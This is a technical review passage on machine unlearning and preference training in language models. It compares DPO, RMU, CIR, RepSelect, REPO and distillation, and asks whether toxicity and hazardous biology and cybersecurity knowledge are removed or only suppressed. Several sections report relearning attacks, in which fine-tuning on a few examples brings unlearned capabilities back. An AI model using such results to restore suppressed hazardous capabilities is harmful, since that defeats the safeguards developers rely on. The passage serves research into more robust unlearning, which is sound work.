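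An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a toxic unit's key has length 1 and its product with the activation after "You are such a piece of" is 3, so the unit switches on. Most other units are off at this point, but *g* gives them a slightly negative number instead of exactly zero. Suppose 1,000 units in earlier layers each have the number −0.1, and DPO moves each of their value vectors by 0.04 along the toxic unit's key. Each unit then shifts the activation by −0.1 × 0.04 = −0.004 along the key, and together they shift it by −4. The product falls from 3 to −1, and the toxic unit stays nearly off. The negative numbers also explain why most of the value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the activations, which surprised Lee and colleagues.

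"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" concludes that DPO bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. Making a few of the toxic units easier to activate returned toxicity to its level before DPO.

### A correction to the account of DPO

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, found that quietening toxic units explains only part of DPO's effect. They took the original version of each of four models and set the 256 most toxic units to their activation levels after DPO, leaving the other units alone. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

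The rest came from small shifts in units throughout the network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the feed-forward units pushed activations less in the toxic direction than before, while the others pushed slightly more. Some units in the first group have value vectors that point away from toxicity, and DPO had increased their activation. When Yang and colleagues copied the new activation levels of the whole first group into the original models, toxicity fell further than after DPO in two models and almost as far in the other two.

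Their results confirm that DPO changes the weights very little, since the cosine similarity between value vectors before and after training was again 0.99. But their percentages describe how DPO reduces toxicity, not what produces it. A tendency could depend on a few units even if what masks it is spread across many.

Using a single direction is another limitation. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 medium into three directions, many units promoted toxicity along one direction and reduced it along another. Atil and colleagues used separate probes and found that the direction also changes from layer to layer.

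Toxicity after DPO thus resembles the facts about athletes' sports after edits guided by causal tracing. In both cases, training changed the model's output, but researchers could still find much of the targeted tendency or facts inside the model, as we would expect if training had suppressed them.

### Before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared facts with other targets in the same models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, before and after post-training. For facts, they used a version of causal tracing. They gave the model a false statement to judge, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one of the model's activations with the corresponding one from a true statement about Paris. The activation matters if the swap moves the model's judgement towards "true".

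Averaging the effects over many statements produced one map of tokens and layers for each model. In Llama, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, including one set of facts taken from the post-training data.

For truthfulness and refusal, they looked for directions in the model's activations instead. Post-training hardly changed the truthfulness direction, which runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. A probe trained on the original Llama classified the post-trained model's activations about as well as a probe trained on the post-trained model itself, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on six sets of statements.

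The refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, changed a great deal in post-training. Du and colleagues found that the post-trained Llama refused all of 100 harmless requests when they added its own refusal direction to its activations, but only 8 when they added the original model's direction instead.

Atil and colleagues take this as evidence that safety behaviours are less stable than factual knowledge. However, their comparison mixes the two senses of location, because it uses a map of layers and tokens for facts and a direction for safety behaviours. The map could stay the same even if the activations for individual facts changed, and they did change somewhat. Du and colleagues found that activations from the original model almost always worked when inserted into the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the original.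 They concluded that post-training had developed new ways of representing facts alongside the old ones.

Truthfulness and refusal make a fairer comparison because both are represented as directions. But telling true statements from false ones is a capacity, not a fact. Post-training was also much more likely to change refusal, since it raised Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 21% to 98%. The refusal direction may have changed because the training targeted refusal, not because tendencies are less stable than knowledge. A better test would use a tendency that the model learns in pretraining and that post-training does not target.

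### Capacities as small changes across layers

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) looked for the weights behind each capacity by finding small weight changes that disable it. For each capacity, they trained additions to the model's weights that made right and wrong answers equally likely. They penalized large changes and any effect on ordinary text. Each addition had rank two, so it responded to only two directions in its input.

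The main comparison used additions to at most ten components of Llama-3.2-1B for each task. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on translation, 28 on moral reasoning, and 43 on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, and its average score on a set of 24 varied tasks was between 0.47 and 0.50, compared with 0.50 originally.

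The sizes of the additions also suggest how deep in the network each capacity lies. The additions for word forms, such as irregular plurals, were largest in the earliest layers, while those for sentence structure were largest in later layers. The additions for complex reasoning peaked in the middle to late layers, and those for creative tasks peaked later still. Capacities therefore lie at different depths, so no single depth distinguishes them from facts.

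Fu and colleagues say the two directions may not be the only ones, or the smallest set, that could cause the capacity. The losses were also partial, and lower accuracy can't show whether training removed a capacity or suppressed it.

Comparing these changes, spread over ten components, with Meng and colleagues' rank-one edit to a single layer does not show that capacities are more spread out than facts. That edit replaced one answer to one question, whereas Fu and colleagues tried to disable a model on a whole class of problems. A large class of facts, such as the sport of every basketball player, would be a closer match for a capacity.

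### Kind or rarity

The targets in these experiments also differ in how common they are. Few training texts mention a particular athlete's sport, but many contain insults, and nearly all contain grammatical sentences. A rival explanation is therefore that rare content is stored in a few weights and common content in many, whether it is a fact or a disposition.

There is some reason to expect this. Training adjusts the weights for an obscure athlete only a few times, and the same name appears each time. Insults follow all sorts of text, so training can adjust many different weights for them. None of the experiments described here was designed to test this explanation, so applying it to them is an inference. The two explanations make different predictions for only two of four possible targets.

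| Target | If kind determines location | If rarity determines location |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact, such as an obscure athlete's sport | Few weights | Few weights |
| Common fact, such as the capital of France | Few weights | Many weights |
| Rare tendency, such as a habit learned from a few examples | Many weights | Few weights |
| Common tendency, such as toxicity | Many weights | Many weights |

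Most of the evidence concerns the first and last rows. The closest evidence for the second row comes from another experiment by Guo and colleagues, who trained models to answer "golf" for every athlete in one sport. The choice of weights mattered much less here than it had for 16 or 64 individual athletes. Both targets consist of facts, so the distinction between facts and tendencies can't explain the different results.

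Rarity could explain the result, but so could a shortcut. A model could satisfy the training by turning "basketball" into "golf" near the output, without changing what it had learned about any athlete. Retraining can't show which explanation is right, because a model that has relearned that half of the forgotten athletes play basketball can reasonably guess the same for the rest.

For the third row, two results involve small amounts of training, though one concerns a capacity. Removing a few neurons restored the old skill of the letter-counting networks that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned, so the fine-tuning had changed a disposition locally, as the rarity explanation predicts. The DPO result counts against that explanation, because Lee and colleagues' training finished after about 6,000 pairs of texts, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, and its effect still spread through the network.

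Lee and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because DPO penalises the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, which favours many tiny changes over a few large ones. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. If they are right, how far a change spreads depends partly on the training method, and neither the kind of thing being changed nor its rarity fully explains it.

A direct test would use the same method to train facts and habits into a model, some of each with many examples and some with few. Researchers could then use the same search to find the smallest set of weights whose deletion removes each one. An easier but partial test could use the 652 facts that Hase and colleagues traced. GPT-J's training data are public, so researchers could count how often each fact appears in them and check whether the rarer facts trace to fewer layers.

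## Whether one method can remove both

If removing a tendency and removing a fact are different kinds of task, a method that does one well will probably do the other badly. Atil and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tried to remove hazardous knowledge and, separately, toxicity from four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B. The loss they used to remove hazardous knowledge lowered toxicity by only 2% to 3%, while a loss they designed for toxicity lowered it by 6% to 24%. They see these results as further evidence that the two are different unlearning problems.

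### A loss built for toxicity

The loss for knowledge is RMU's, except that it considers only the direction of the activations and ignores their length. For toxicity, Atil and colleagues replaced the random direction with directions that carry information about toxicity. They chose nine layers, three early, three in the middle and three late. At each one they trained a probe to tell toxic texts from harmless ones, using the activation at the text's last token. If *d*ᵢ stands for the weights of the probe at layer *i*, the forget term is

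$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F} \sum_{i \in I} \left( M^{\,i}_{\text{updated}}(x_{\text{last}}) \cdot d_i \right)^2$$

where *F* is a set of toxic comments, *I* is the set of nine layers and *x*_last is the last token of a comment. The term is zero when the activation at every chosen layer is perpendicular to that layer's toxicity direction.

Suppose that at one layer a toxic comment has the activation (3, 1) and the toxicity direction is (1, 0). This layer adds 3² = 9 to the loss. Training can reduce that to 0 by moving the activation to (0, 1), which doesn't change the second coordinate. If that coordinate encodes the comment's topic, the model keeps the topic information, whereas RMU would scramble it too.

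This loss changes how the model represents toxic comments it reads, and affects what it writes only indirectly. If training succeeded completely, the model might also become worse at recognising insults. Atil and colleagues did not test for this, and a model could lose that ability with hardly any change in its MMLU score.

Atil and colleagues used a separate direction for each layer because their probes found different toxicity directions in different layers. In Llama, most pairs of directions from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the early layers differed most. However, two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space would usually have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so many of the toxicity directions may still have a good deal in common. Atil and colleagues trained no probes for hazardous knowledge, whose directions may vary just as much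 from layer to layer.

### One layer or nine

RMU computes its loss at one layer, while Atil and colleagues' probe-based toxicity loss uses nine. When they varied how many layers their loss used in Llama, one or two layers barely reduced toxicity. Three or more worked better on average, though the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number. An RMU-style loss may therefore do badly on toxicity because it uses too few layers, not because toxicity is a tendency. Testing this would require running the RMU-style loss at nine layers on toxicity and the probe-based loss on hazardous knowledge, but they report neither experiment.

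RMU also failed at unlearning knowledge in most of their models. The table gives their combined score, which rises as the model forgets more and falls as it loses general ability.

| Model | Knowledge: untouched | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: Atil and colleagues' loss | Toxicity: untouched | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: Atil and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
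| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Mistral was the only model in which RMU did much better on knowledge than on toxicity. RMU hardly changed either score in the other three models, so their results are not evidence that it works for facts but not for tendencies.

The toxicity results are also hard to interpret because the examples that trained the probes come from TRuST, the same collection as the classifier that scored the models' output. The loss and the test therefore share one definition of toxicity, including any mistakes in it. In Olmo, the loss at the late layers rose sharply during training, yet the model's toxicity fell, so something other than the intended change may have lowered it. Atil and colleagues also did no relearning test, so we can't tell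 from their results whether they removed toxicity or suppressed it.

### Checking the combined score

An untouched model has unlearned nothing, so a score of 0.29 looks odd. The score is a product,

$$S = \bar{U} \cdot \bar{R}, \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{R - 0.25}{0.75}$$

where R̄ is the MMLU accuracy *R* rescaled for chance, with any value below 0 counted as 0. For toxicity, Ū is 1 minus the toxicity rate. For knowledge, Atil and colleagues say only that they correct WMDP accuracy for chance in a similar way. Since lower accuracy means better unlearning, they must also subtract the result from 1.

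Published figures for the unmodified Llama support this reading. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured 65.1% on MMLU, and 64.0% and 57.6% on filtered versions of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. After correction for chance, the MMLU score gives R̄ = 0.53. The two WMDP scores average 60.8%, or 0.48 after the same correction, so Ū = 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The product of R̄ and Ū is 0.28, close to the reported 0.29. Without the subtraction from 1, the product would be 0.26.

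The untouched model scores this well because it already gets many hazardous questions wrong. Perfect unlearning with no damage would score only 0.53, so the useful range for Llama runs from about 0.28 to 0.53. On that scale, Mistral's rise from 0.28 to 0.43 is large.

The score of 0.00 for Llama is a serious failure. Ū could be zero only if the model answered every WMDP question correctly, so R̄ must be zero, or close enough to round to it. This means the method for removing hazardous knowledge reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy to the level of guessing.

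Llama's combined score rose from 0.34 to 0.43, which under the formula requires toxicity to fall by roughly 17 percentage points if R̄ stayed at 0.53. A relative cut of 24% would be too small for that, so "6% to 24%" evidently means percentage points. Atil and colleagues count Mistral among the models whose toxicity improved most, but its combined score rose only from 0.32 to 0.34, presumably because it lost some general knowledge.

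### Earlier results with the same methods

Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, treated toxicity and hazardous knowledge as one problem. They used ordinary RMU on Zephyr-7B, a post-trained version of Mistral. The share of toxic completions fell from 20.5% to 14.6%, and the average on ten tests of general ability did not drop. RMU also lowered accuracy on hazardous knowledge from 63.6% to 31.3% in biology and from 43.6% to 27.6% in cybersecurity, while lowering the MMLU score by less than two points. Atil and colleagues' formula gives a rise from 0.27 to 0.39 for these results, almost the same as the rise from 0.28 to 0.40 that they report for RMU on Mistral.

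So the two groups agree about RMU's effect on knowledge but disagree about its effect on toxicity, which fell by six points in Kadhe and colleagues' test. That test was easier in one respect, because the forget set and the test prompts both came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Atil and colleagues trained on one collection of toxic comments and tested on prompts from another, *RealToxicityPrompts*, so their models had to generalise further.

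Kadhe and colleagues proposed splitting the forget set, unlearning each part in a separate copy of the original model, and merging the resulting models. Splitting the toxic statements by the group they attacked reduced toxicity further, by a third, to 9.9%. Splitting the hazardous texts into biology and cybersecurity reduced accuracy in biology by an eighth, to 27.6%. Since chance accuracy is 25%, this cut accuracy above chance by more than half, from 6.3 points to 2.6. Splitting therefore helped with both targets, so its success with toxicity is not evidence that tendencies are special because they take many forms.

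The best evidence for a difference comes from another method that Kadhe and colleagues tried, task vector negation. The developer first trains the model *on* the forget set, then reverses the change:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - (\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta)$$

The method reverses the change that training makes to each weight, so a weight of 0.50 that training raises to 0.53 ends up at 0.47. This cut Zephyr's toxicity to 5.7%, far lower than RMU did, and Llama-2-7B's from 16.0% to 4.3%. In preliminary experiments on hazardous knowledge, however, Kadhe and colleagues could not get the method to work without harming the model's general performance.

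They give no figures for that failure, which may be due to the forget sets. For toxicity, they used only statements that human annotators had rated toxic. For hazardous knowledge, they used the papers and code that Li and colleagues collected for WMDP. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, point out that these collections are mostly harmless text. Training on them teaches a model a lot of ordinary biology and programming, and reversing that training would damage its knowledge of both.

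### Why unlearning Paris also hits Madrid

Sondej and Yang think unlearning both damages models and fails to last because it changes representations that the target shares with harmless text. For example, a training step can make "Paris" less likely in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" by weakening the link between France and Paris. It can also do so by damaging what the model has learned about the word "capital", or its tendency to give the answer right after "is".

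Researchers computed the weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and compared it with the updates for other sentences. Its cosine similarity with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 0.84. For less similar facts, such as which elements salt and water contain, it was about 0.1. For the same fact about Paris in other languages, it was 0.54 in German, 0.48 in Spanish, 0.16 in Russian and 0.04 in Portuguese. The update was therefore much more similar to the one for a different fact in nearly the same words than to the one for the same fact in Portuguese. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that when developers retrain an unlearned model on harmless texts, the topic of those texts is not the main factor in how much the model recovers. The paper proposes similar syntax as the explanation.

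The arithmetic of training explains the overlap. For one token, the update to a matrix of weights is the product of two vectors, the activation *a* that enters the layer and the gradient *g*, which describes how the layer's output should change. After the update, the layer's output for any other activation *b* changes by

$$g\,(a \cdot b)$$

so the effect on another sentence depends on how much its activation resembles *a*.

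Suppose the activation for the Paris sentence is (7, 3, 0) and the one for the Madrid sentence is (7, 0, 3). The first coordinate represents what all sentences about capitals share, the second is specific to France, and the third is specific to Spain. An update computed from the Paris sentence changes the layer's output for Paris by 7² + 3² = 58 times *g* and its output for Madrid by 7² = 49 times *g*, which is 84% as much. If a developer first deletes the shared coordinate, the update uses (0, 3, 0) instead, which changes the output for Paris by 9 times *g* and leaves the output for Madrid unchanged. The developer can then make the update larger to compensate for its weaker effect on Paris.

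Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, or CIR, does this with directions that it finds automatically. The program collects activations over the forget set, computes their mean, and then finds their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Before each update it removes the mean direction *m* and the first *k* components *p*ᵢ, all scaled to length 1:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

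The method treats the gradients the same way. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and any number from 12 to 48 worked about as well.

### The 0.1% threshold

To find out when unlearning lasts, Sondej and Yang made 50 unlearning runs and followed each with the same retraining. They recorded the model's accuracy on hazardous questions when its loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining never raised accuracy above that level, but it usually reversed any forgetting that came later. They think accuracy recovers because an attacker's texts, even on different facts, also use the shared representations and so repair them. They found the 0.1% figure by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models or targets.

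They then compared CIR with two older methods on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining each unlearned model on hazardous facts that were not in the test. They stopped CIR at 0.1% disruption but allowed the older methods 3%, because at 0.1% these had achieved almost nothing. After retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was still 30 times that of the best older method on cybersecurity and 80 times on biology. These ratios are so large partly because the older methods had little lasting effect. An 80-fold advantage means that the best older method's lasting reduction on biology was about one percentage point at most.

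Xiao and colleagues tested CIR independently on the same model. It lowered accuracy on cybersecurity from 57.6% to 20.2%, and retraining brought it back to 37.2%. On biology, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 22.1% and returned to 29.7%. After RMU, retraining restored accuracy to 54.6% on cybersecurity and 49.8% on biology. CIR clearly withstood retraining better than RMU, but nearly half of the lost cybersecurity accuracy still came back.

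### When the target itself is common

CIR treats common directions as irrelevant to the target without checking whether they are. Sondej and Yang warn that this suits knowledge, whose representations are fairly rare, but not tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations are "often quite common across training texts". They leave this problem to future work, although *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, from the same line of research, calls unlearning tendencies the "holy grail".

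If the forget set consists of insults, every text in it expresses contempt, so contempt is part of the mean, which CIR removes first. The update then uses only what distinguishes one insult from another. The model might forget particular insults but remain just as likely to insult people.

But this argument applies to facts as well as to tendencies like contempt. If every text in a forget set repeated that Paris is the capital of France, CIR would remove the representation of that fact from its updates too. The result depends on how often the target recurs in the texts from which the program computes the common directions. A developer can instead compute them from texts in which contempt is rare, such as polite replies to the same prompts.

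Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tried this with a successor to CIR that shrinks the common directions instead of deleting them, and shrinks the most prominent ones most. They tested it on three models and five targets: hazardous biology, cybersecurity, facts about ten famous people, replies that encourage cruelty to animals, and flattery. Their main experiments still computed the common directions from the forget set, but a follow-up compared this with computing them from the retain set. With the stronger of two ways of shrinking, the retain set gave better results for cruelty and flattery in all three models, as the argument about frequency predicts. It also gave better results for the famous people, but the choice made little difference for biology and cybersecurity.

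The famous people are the informative case because knowledge about them is factual. Their forget set has 801 passages about ten people, so each person appears about 80 times, whereas each hazardous fact appears in three sentences. The split between the five targets therefore matches the amount of repetition better than the distinction between facts and tendencies. Another possible explanation is that the retain sets for people, cruelty and flattery matched their forget sets more closely than the general web text used for the hazardous subjects matched theirs. Under either explanation, the difference comes from the data rather than the kind of target.

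Another step in the method divides the targets in the same way. Models that have had safety training seldom encourage cruelty by default, so the update may have little to act on. Sondej and colleagues therefore first train a small temporary add-on that brings the behaviour out, and compute the update while the add-on is active. Leaving out this step made no difference for hazardous knowledge, but it reduced the benefit by between 14% and 66% for cruelty, flattery and, again, the famous people.

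One method can thus weaken both facts and tendencies. For every model and target, the probability of the target text after retraining was lower with RepSelect than with any of five rival methods, but the size of the reduction varied. In Llama, the probability per token of the hazardous biology answers was 3.8% after retraining, 77% lower than the 16.8% for a model that had never unlearned anything. For cruelty to animals, the reduction was about 13%.

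Sondej and colleagues respond that small reductions in token probability compound. If each token is 13% less likely, a reply of 50 tokens keeps only 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. This argument is good for a fact, which has few correct wordings, but much weaker for a tendency. A model can encourage cruelty in many ways, so making one reply a thousand times less likely doesn't prevent it from writing another.

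The gap between 77% and 13% may have a cause other than frequency. Sondej and colleagues chose cruelty to animals because it requires no specialist knowledge. Someone who retrains a model to answer questions about viruses has to restore information, and retraining on other facts doesn't supply it. To restore cruelty, they only have to make the model willing to use things it already knows, such as that animals need food and feel pain. No developer would want to remove that knowledge, so any method has less to delete.

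## Whether the removed thing comes back

Retraining an unlearned model can bring back what it lost, but it can also teach the model the same thing from scratch. A relearning test measures whether the target returns faster or more fully than it would if it had really been removed, but that baseline is hard to set.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) uses networks that recognise handwritten digits to illustrate how accuracy after retraining can overstate how much knowledge survived unlearning. After five different methods had made networks unlearn the digit 3, refitting each network's last layer on all ten digits raised its accuracy on 3s to between 96.8% and 98.5%. A network trained from scratch without any 3s reached 95.3% after the same refitting, because what it had learned from the other digits was nearly enough to recognise 3s.

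### Recovering some facts by teaching others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by never retraining on the facts they test. They split a set of removed facts at random into two parts, T and V, retrain the unlearned model on T, and measure its accuracy on V. The facts are independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help in guessing the year Pac-Man came out. If the model does well on V after retraining only on T, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

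The idea behind the test is a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer in that world trained a model and then unlearned the date. If the method really removes the date, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two worlds the model came from. With θ for the trained weights, *U* for the unlearning procedure and *Y* for the true answer, the condition is

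$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Accuracy on V is a practical substitute for this quantity.

Retraining on T can improve the model's answers on V because unlearning may have given the model a general habit of answering such questions badly. Training on correct answers to the questions in T would break that habit, which had also been suppressing the answers in V.

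Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts, each with 628 for retraining and 157 for testing. Llama-3-8B had learned three of the sets in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. The fourth set was random birthdays for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. To remove the facts, they tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

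They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was above 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The rate isn't adjusted for guessing, which would score 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original model's accuracy above chance. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other questions to chance, retraining brought back the years of historical events.

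Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect facts that are certainly still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

The test is still in use. Xiao and colleagues used it to check whether MCU, an addition to existing unlearning methods, makes models more resistant to retraining. They compared models whose accuracy was almost equal after unlearning, because a gain of 20 points is hard to interpret when one model started at 25% and another at 40%. The models unlearned with MCU recovered less accuracy.

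### The birthdays that stayed lost

In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered the random birthdays as well. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared in the set more than once with different birthdays. Once they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU.

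A rate of 35% may mean almost no recovery. If the original model scored 98%, that rate would correspond to an accuracy of 34%, and a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining on T.

So the same methods suppressed one set of facts and apparently removed another. Both sets consist of dates, so the kind of target can't explain the difference. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training can easily reverse, as Jain and colleagues found with their letter-counting networks. Another possible explanation is that a random birthday is unrelated to anything else the model has learned, so the network stores it in isolation. Roger doubts this, because the exact year of a historical event seems just as isolated, and those years came back.

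In the check with the two halves of the network, the birthdays also came from fine-tuning, yet they returned because the unlearning couldn't reach the layers that held them. Whether a fact returns may therefore depend on whether unlearning changes the weights that supply it, and fine-tuned facts may be easier to reach. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but the result is a reason to distrust tests that use invented facts, since they may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

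### Why a tendency has no such test

Deeb and Roger say their test doesn't cover capacities such as coding, because coding is hard to divide into parts that don't help with one another. For the same reason, they dropped the WMDP questions that test skill at reading code.

The same problem arises with toxicity. Suppose a developer retrains a detoxified model on half of a collection of insults, and the model then writes insults like those in the other half. The first half may have taught the model to be insulting, and it might have taught the same to a model that had never written insults. If the collection had contained dates instead, only information already in the weights could explain such a result.

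A set of 157 dates contains 157 separate answers, whereas a tendency to insult people is closer to a single setting that training on any toxic text can increase. Dividing the insults by form, with slurs in T and sarcasm in V, wouldn't solve the problem, because a model could learn contempt from slurs and express it as sarcasm.

Some facts have this problem too. A model that relearns a few hundred regular English plurals can guess the rest, and Guo and colleagues couldn't interpret the results of retraining on athletes who all played the same sport. The test works for arbitrary facts, which a model can't guess from a rule, but fails for anything a model can generalise from examples. That includes all tendencies, most skills and many facts.

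### Toxicity after ten toxic examples

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues ran a relearning test on toxicity in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, which introduced the method REPO. Like DPO, REPO trains the model on pairs of civil and toxic continuations, but it is designed to make the model's activations on the two indistinguishable.

To do this, REPO adds a second, much smaller network, the discriminator. It looks at the last-layer activation for each token and estimates the probability that the token comes from a toxic continuation. The two networks train against each other. The discriminator minimises its own prediction loss, *L*_dom, while the language model minimises

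$$\alpha \, L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{dom}}$$

The minus sign means that the language model is trained to make the discriminator do badly. The retain term keeps the model's predictions on civil text close to those of a frozen copy.

Suppose the discriminator gives a token from an insult a 90% probability of being toxic, so its loss on that token is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If training changes the language model's activations until the discriminator can do no better than 50%, the loss rises to about 0.69. The language model computes its next-token probabilities from the last-layer activations, so if these are the same in the middle of an insult as in the middle of a civil reply, the model is no more likely to produce insulting text after one than after the other.

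To test relearning, Sepahvand and colleagues retrained each detoxified model on ten toxic examples from the forget set. The table gives average toxicity scores for GPT-2 Medium on the kind of text used for unlearning. The untouched model scored 0.281. NPO is negative preference optimization, and Circuit Breakers pushes activations on unwanted text away from their original directions. The last column is calculated from the others.

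| Method | After unlearning | After ten toxic examples | Share of the reduction that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.116 | 0.169 | 32% |
| DPO | 0.144 | 0.200 | 41% |
| NPO | 0.143 | 0.202 | 43% |
| RMU | 0.215 | 0.253 | 58% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.438 | 198% |

REPO ended with the lowest toxicity mostly because it started with the lowest. Ten examples raised its score by 0.053, nearly as much as DPO's (0.056). REPO's advantage is clearer on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, where 29% of the toxicity it had removed returned, compared with 46% for DPO.

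The ten examples must have taught the Circuit Breakers model something beyond what unlearning had removed, because it ended up far more toxic than it was before unlearning. Similarly, RMU had barely changed Gemma-2B's toxicity (from 0.208 to 0.206), so there was almost nothing to recover, but ten toxic examples still raised it to 0.329.

That rise of 0.12 is more than twice the rise after REPO or DPO in GPT-2 Medium. The two cases involve different models, and RMU may have damaged Gemma in ways that made it easier to change. But the rise shows that teaching could account for everything in the table. The missing control is the untouched model retrained on the same ten examples. If its score also rose by about 0.05, the figures for REPO and DPO would not be evidence that toxicity had remained in the model.

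Other evidence suggests that some of the toxic disposition was still in the model. Lee, Bai and colleagues found the toxic units intact in GPT-2 after DPO. The keys and values of the units most closely aligned with toxicity also pointed in nearly the same directions after REPO, which Sepahvand and colleagues present as erasing the features behind toxicity. REPO did change the weights considerably more than DPO, especially in the later layers.

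When Sepahvand and colleagues retrained the GPT-2 models on civil examples instead, toxicity on the same test rose by at most 0.005. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training Mistral on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, raised both the average toxicity of its replies to harmful requests and the toxicity of the worst replies. A tendency can therefore appear after retraining on text that doesn't display it, which makes its return even harder to attribute.

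### Comparison with a model that never learned

A model that never had the target is a better standard, because it shows how much retraining teaches by itself. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built such models for two capacities that Deeb and Roger's test couldn't be used on. They trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. They also trained a second pair on arithmetic, leaving multiplication and division out of the oracle's training.

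They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had now unlearned Korean. But when they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model improved much faster than the oracle.

A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern. So two models can give the same answers and still differ in what they can recover, depending on what they learned before. This is the clearest evidence for distinguishing suppression from removal, and it concerns capacities rather than isolated facts.

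Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs. A developer has no oracle to copy, but Lee, Foote and colleagues found that an unlearned model can take its place. They used existing methods, including RMU, to suppress either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled each resulting model into a fresh network. The fresh network learns only from the outputs, where the suppressed capacity hardly appears. The fresh networks resisted retraining much better than the models they copied, and some came close to the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. RMU had worked poorly there even before distillation, leaving 62% accuracy on the arithmetic the model was meant to keep, compared with 80% for the best method.

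Distilling into a fresh network costs nearly as much as training from scratch. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α, which here has nothing to do with the retain term, sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and gains a little noise. More damage made the result more resistant to retraining but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the oracle's resistance for 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needs. It also improved resistance on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a model that other people had pretrained, but MMLU scores fell by nearly 5%, and some other methods offered an equally good compromise.

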